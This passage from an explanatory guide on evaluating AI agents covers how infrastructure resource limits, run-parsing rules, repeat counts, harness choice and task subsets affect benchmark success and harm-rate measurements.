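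The computers that run the tasks need checking too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down a task's *container* (an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power) as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic's engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits.

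| Resource limit | Failures caused by infrastructure | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. The rest came from agents using methods that a tighter limit would have ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Raising the limit that far changes what the test measures, because the advantage shifts from agents that write lean code to agents that use heavy tools.

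The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also suggests that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for its version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

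### Publish the settings, including the rule for unreadable runs

A published score should come with the sampling settings, the parser, the retry rule, the resource limits and the exact versions of the model and harness. Without these, nobody can rerun the test or work out why a second laboratory gets a different result. The prompt should be published too. Zhu and colleagues compare a benchmark with a prompt of about 200 words to a harness with a prompt of about 2,000 words, which includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Evaluators may report a result from either one as a measure of the model's skill with tools.

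Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that the scoring program can't read. Suppose that of 100 runs, 10 are harmful, 60 are safe and 30 are unparseable. The harm rate depends on what happens to those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Harm rate | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10/100 = 10% | The deployed harness would also reject the output and do nothing |
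| Drop them | 10/70 = 14.3% | The deployed harness would ask again until it got a readable answer, and the new answers would resemble the readable ones |
| Count them as harmful | 40/100 = 40% | Nobody knows what they contain, and the evaluator wants the worst case |

The choice can change which model looks safer. A second model with 12 harmful runs, 88 safe ones and none unreadable has a harm rate of 12% either way. It looks worse than the first model if the first model's rate is reported as 10%, but better if that rate is reported as 14.3%.

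None of the three figures is satisfactory for a test of dispositions, because a broken format doesn't show what the model was trying to do. The evaluator should read the raw proposals. If 6 of the 30 malformed ones contained a harmful command, the model proposed harm in 16% of runs, even though the harness carried it out in only 10%. If the raw text is missing, the evaluator should report a range from 10% to 40%, which doesn't yet account for chance.

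Researchers who choose an analysis rule after seeing the results can easily pick the most flattering one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the October revision of the six-model study, Gringras (2026) repeated the main analysis under 18 combinations of choices, including how to treat unreadable answers, and ran a wider check covering 384 combinations. A conclusion that holds under nearly all of them is much safer than one that depends on a particular rule.

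### Repeat the runs

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose work on temperature 0 appeared earlier, also calculated how many times to repeat a benchmark. Their figures follow from a standard formula:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete passes through the benchmark for each agent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next, and $\delta$ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The typical standard deviation on SWE-Bench-Verified was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per agent on the benchmark's 500 problems. For a 10-point difference, a single pass may be enough. The harnesses tested never shortened the conversation,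 so these figures exclude any variation that compaction adds.

An average can also hide how dependable an agent is. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A developer who can check each answer may care most about the 52.9%, but someone who lets the agent work unsupervised on real files should look at how often it behaves well every time.

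Measuring rare harm takes even more runs. If an agent does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs, its harm rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same 95% confidence calculation that gave 3% for 100 runs. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

The runs are seldom fully independent, though. Evaluators often get 300 runs by giving an agent 30 tasks ten times each, and ten runs of one task can resemble each other closely. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. If that share is $\rho$ and each task gets $m$ runs, then $n$ runs carry roughly as much information about new tasks as

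$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1% to about 5%. An evaluator who wants to know about harm across many kinds of work should therefore add tasks before adding repeats. Repeats are better for finding out how consistently an agent handles one dangerous task. NIST has tested statistical models that separate these sources of variation, using 22 language models and three benchmarks.

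### Swap one component, replay the failures and test again

Once the evaluator knows how much results vary by chance, they can change one component and see whether the results change by more than that. Suppose an agent has five components (sampler, output format, parser, retry rule and compaction) and one alternative for each. Testing every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 configurations, but changing one component at a time takes only six, including the deployed setup itself. Single changes will miss faults that appear only when two components interact, so it makes sense to also test changing a few pairs together where both components handle the same text, such as the output format and the parser.

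The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a swap cuts harmful runs from 40% to 10%, about 30 runs of each configuration will usually be enough to detect the change. If it cuts them from 4% to 2%, the evaluator needs about 1,140 runs of each.

A small budget is better spent replaying failed runs with the suspected component replaced, as in the test proposed for Yue's deleted email. Some replays don't need the model. For example, an engineer can feed the saved proposals from old runs to a new parser to see whether it would have dropped a tool call. This shows how each call would have changed, but not what the agent would have done next.

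The last step is to test again after any change to the harness, since the old results apply to a configuration that no longer exists. Even a small change can matter. Anthropic added a few lines of text to Claude Code to limit word counts, and they lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Benchmarks also change between versions, so an agent's score could rise with no change to the agent. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which agents could solve several that none had solved before.

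### Should every evaluator use the same harness?

Zhu and colleagues propose a standard harness for comparing models. It would fix how the software calls the model, stores the conversation, reads tool calls and resets the test environment, but each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which holds the air's density, temperature and speed constant so that engineers can compare wings. Companies could still build their products differently. The standard would have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores across versions.

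The main objection to testing every model in the same harness is that the harness favours the models that suit it and may not resemble anything people use. Zhu and colleagues answer the concern about realism by comparing an evaluation to a written examination, which can't reproduce a job but does give comparable results. They also reject Claude Code and Codex as standards, because each company tunes its product for its own models. Another company's model would get a score that partly measured how well it works with tools designed for a different model.

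That argument also applies to a neutral harness. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source library from Hugging Face, as the reference version, and they cite the Princeton leaderboard as evidence that a shared harness is feasible. The Princeton team built CORE-Agent with smolagents, and Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 with it. In Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 36 points lower than Opus 4.5, so anyone who used the CORE-Agent ranking to choose a model for Claude Code would have chosen the weaker one. The wind tunnel is a poor analogy here because developers train models in their own harnesses, which has no equivalent for wings. Kapoor writes that the team had assumed models and harnesses were only loosely linked, and that it is now looking for harnesses that suit particular models.

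A standard harness is still valuable because other laboratories can reproduce the comparison, but its results should be described only as the performance of several models in that harness. A sensible compromise is to run each model in both the standard harness and the one its developer recommends. If the same model wins both times, the ranking is fairly secure. If the order reverses, the evaluator should publish both results rather than average them. Running both costs more and sacrifices some reproducibility, a trade-off that Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also describes for tests that use products like Claude Code.

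### Choosing what to test

Nobody can test every configuration. Five models, four harnesses, three temperatures, two parsers and two compaction settings make 240 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 72,000 runs. Long tasks are also expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5.4 once on a benchmark of long computer jobs costs about $4,000, so nine passes with a single configuration would cost about $36,000.

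Evaluators should first test the deployed product's default configuration, since most users never change it. They should then vary the components that could turn an ordinary mistake into permanent damage. For an agent that manages email, these are the approval gate, compaction and the retry rule. For one that only answers questions about a read-only database, the parser and the output format probably matter more. A short screening test of each component can show where to use the remaining runs, though it will detect only large effects.

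Evaluators can also use fewer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of each benchmark that ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full set. They needed 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, which cut evaluation time by 84.9%. For its successor, OSWorld 2.0, they needed 52 of 63, so the saving was small. They chose these subsets to preserve success scores, not harm scores. A task that every agent completes adds little to a ranking of success, so this method might discard it, even if it is the only task in which some agents delete the wrong folder along the way. Evaluators testing for safety should keep such tasks and save money elsewhere.
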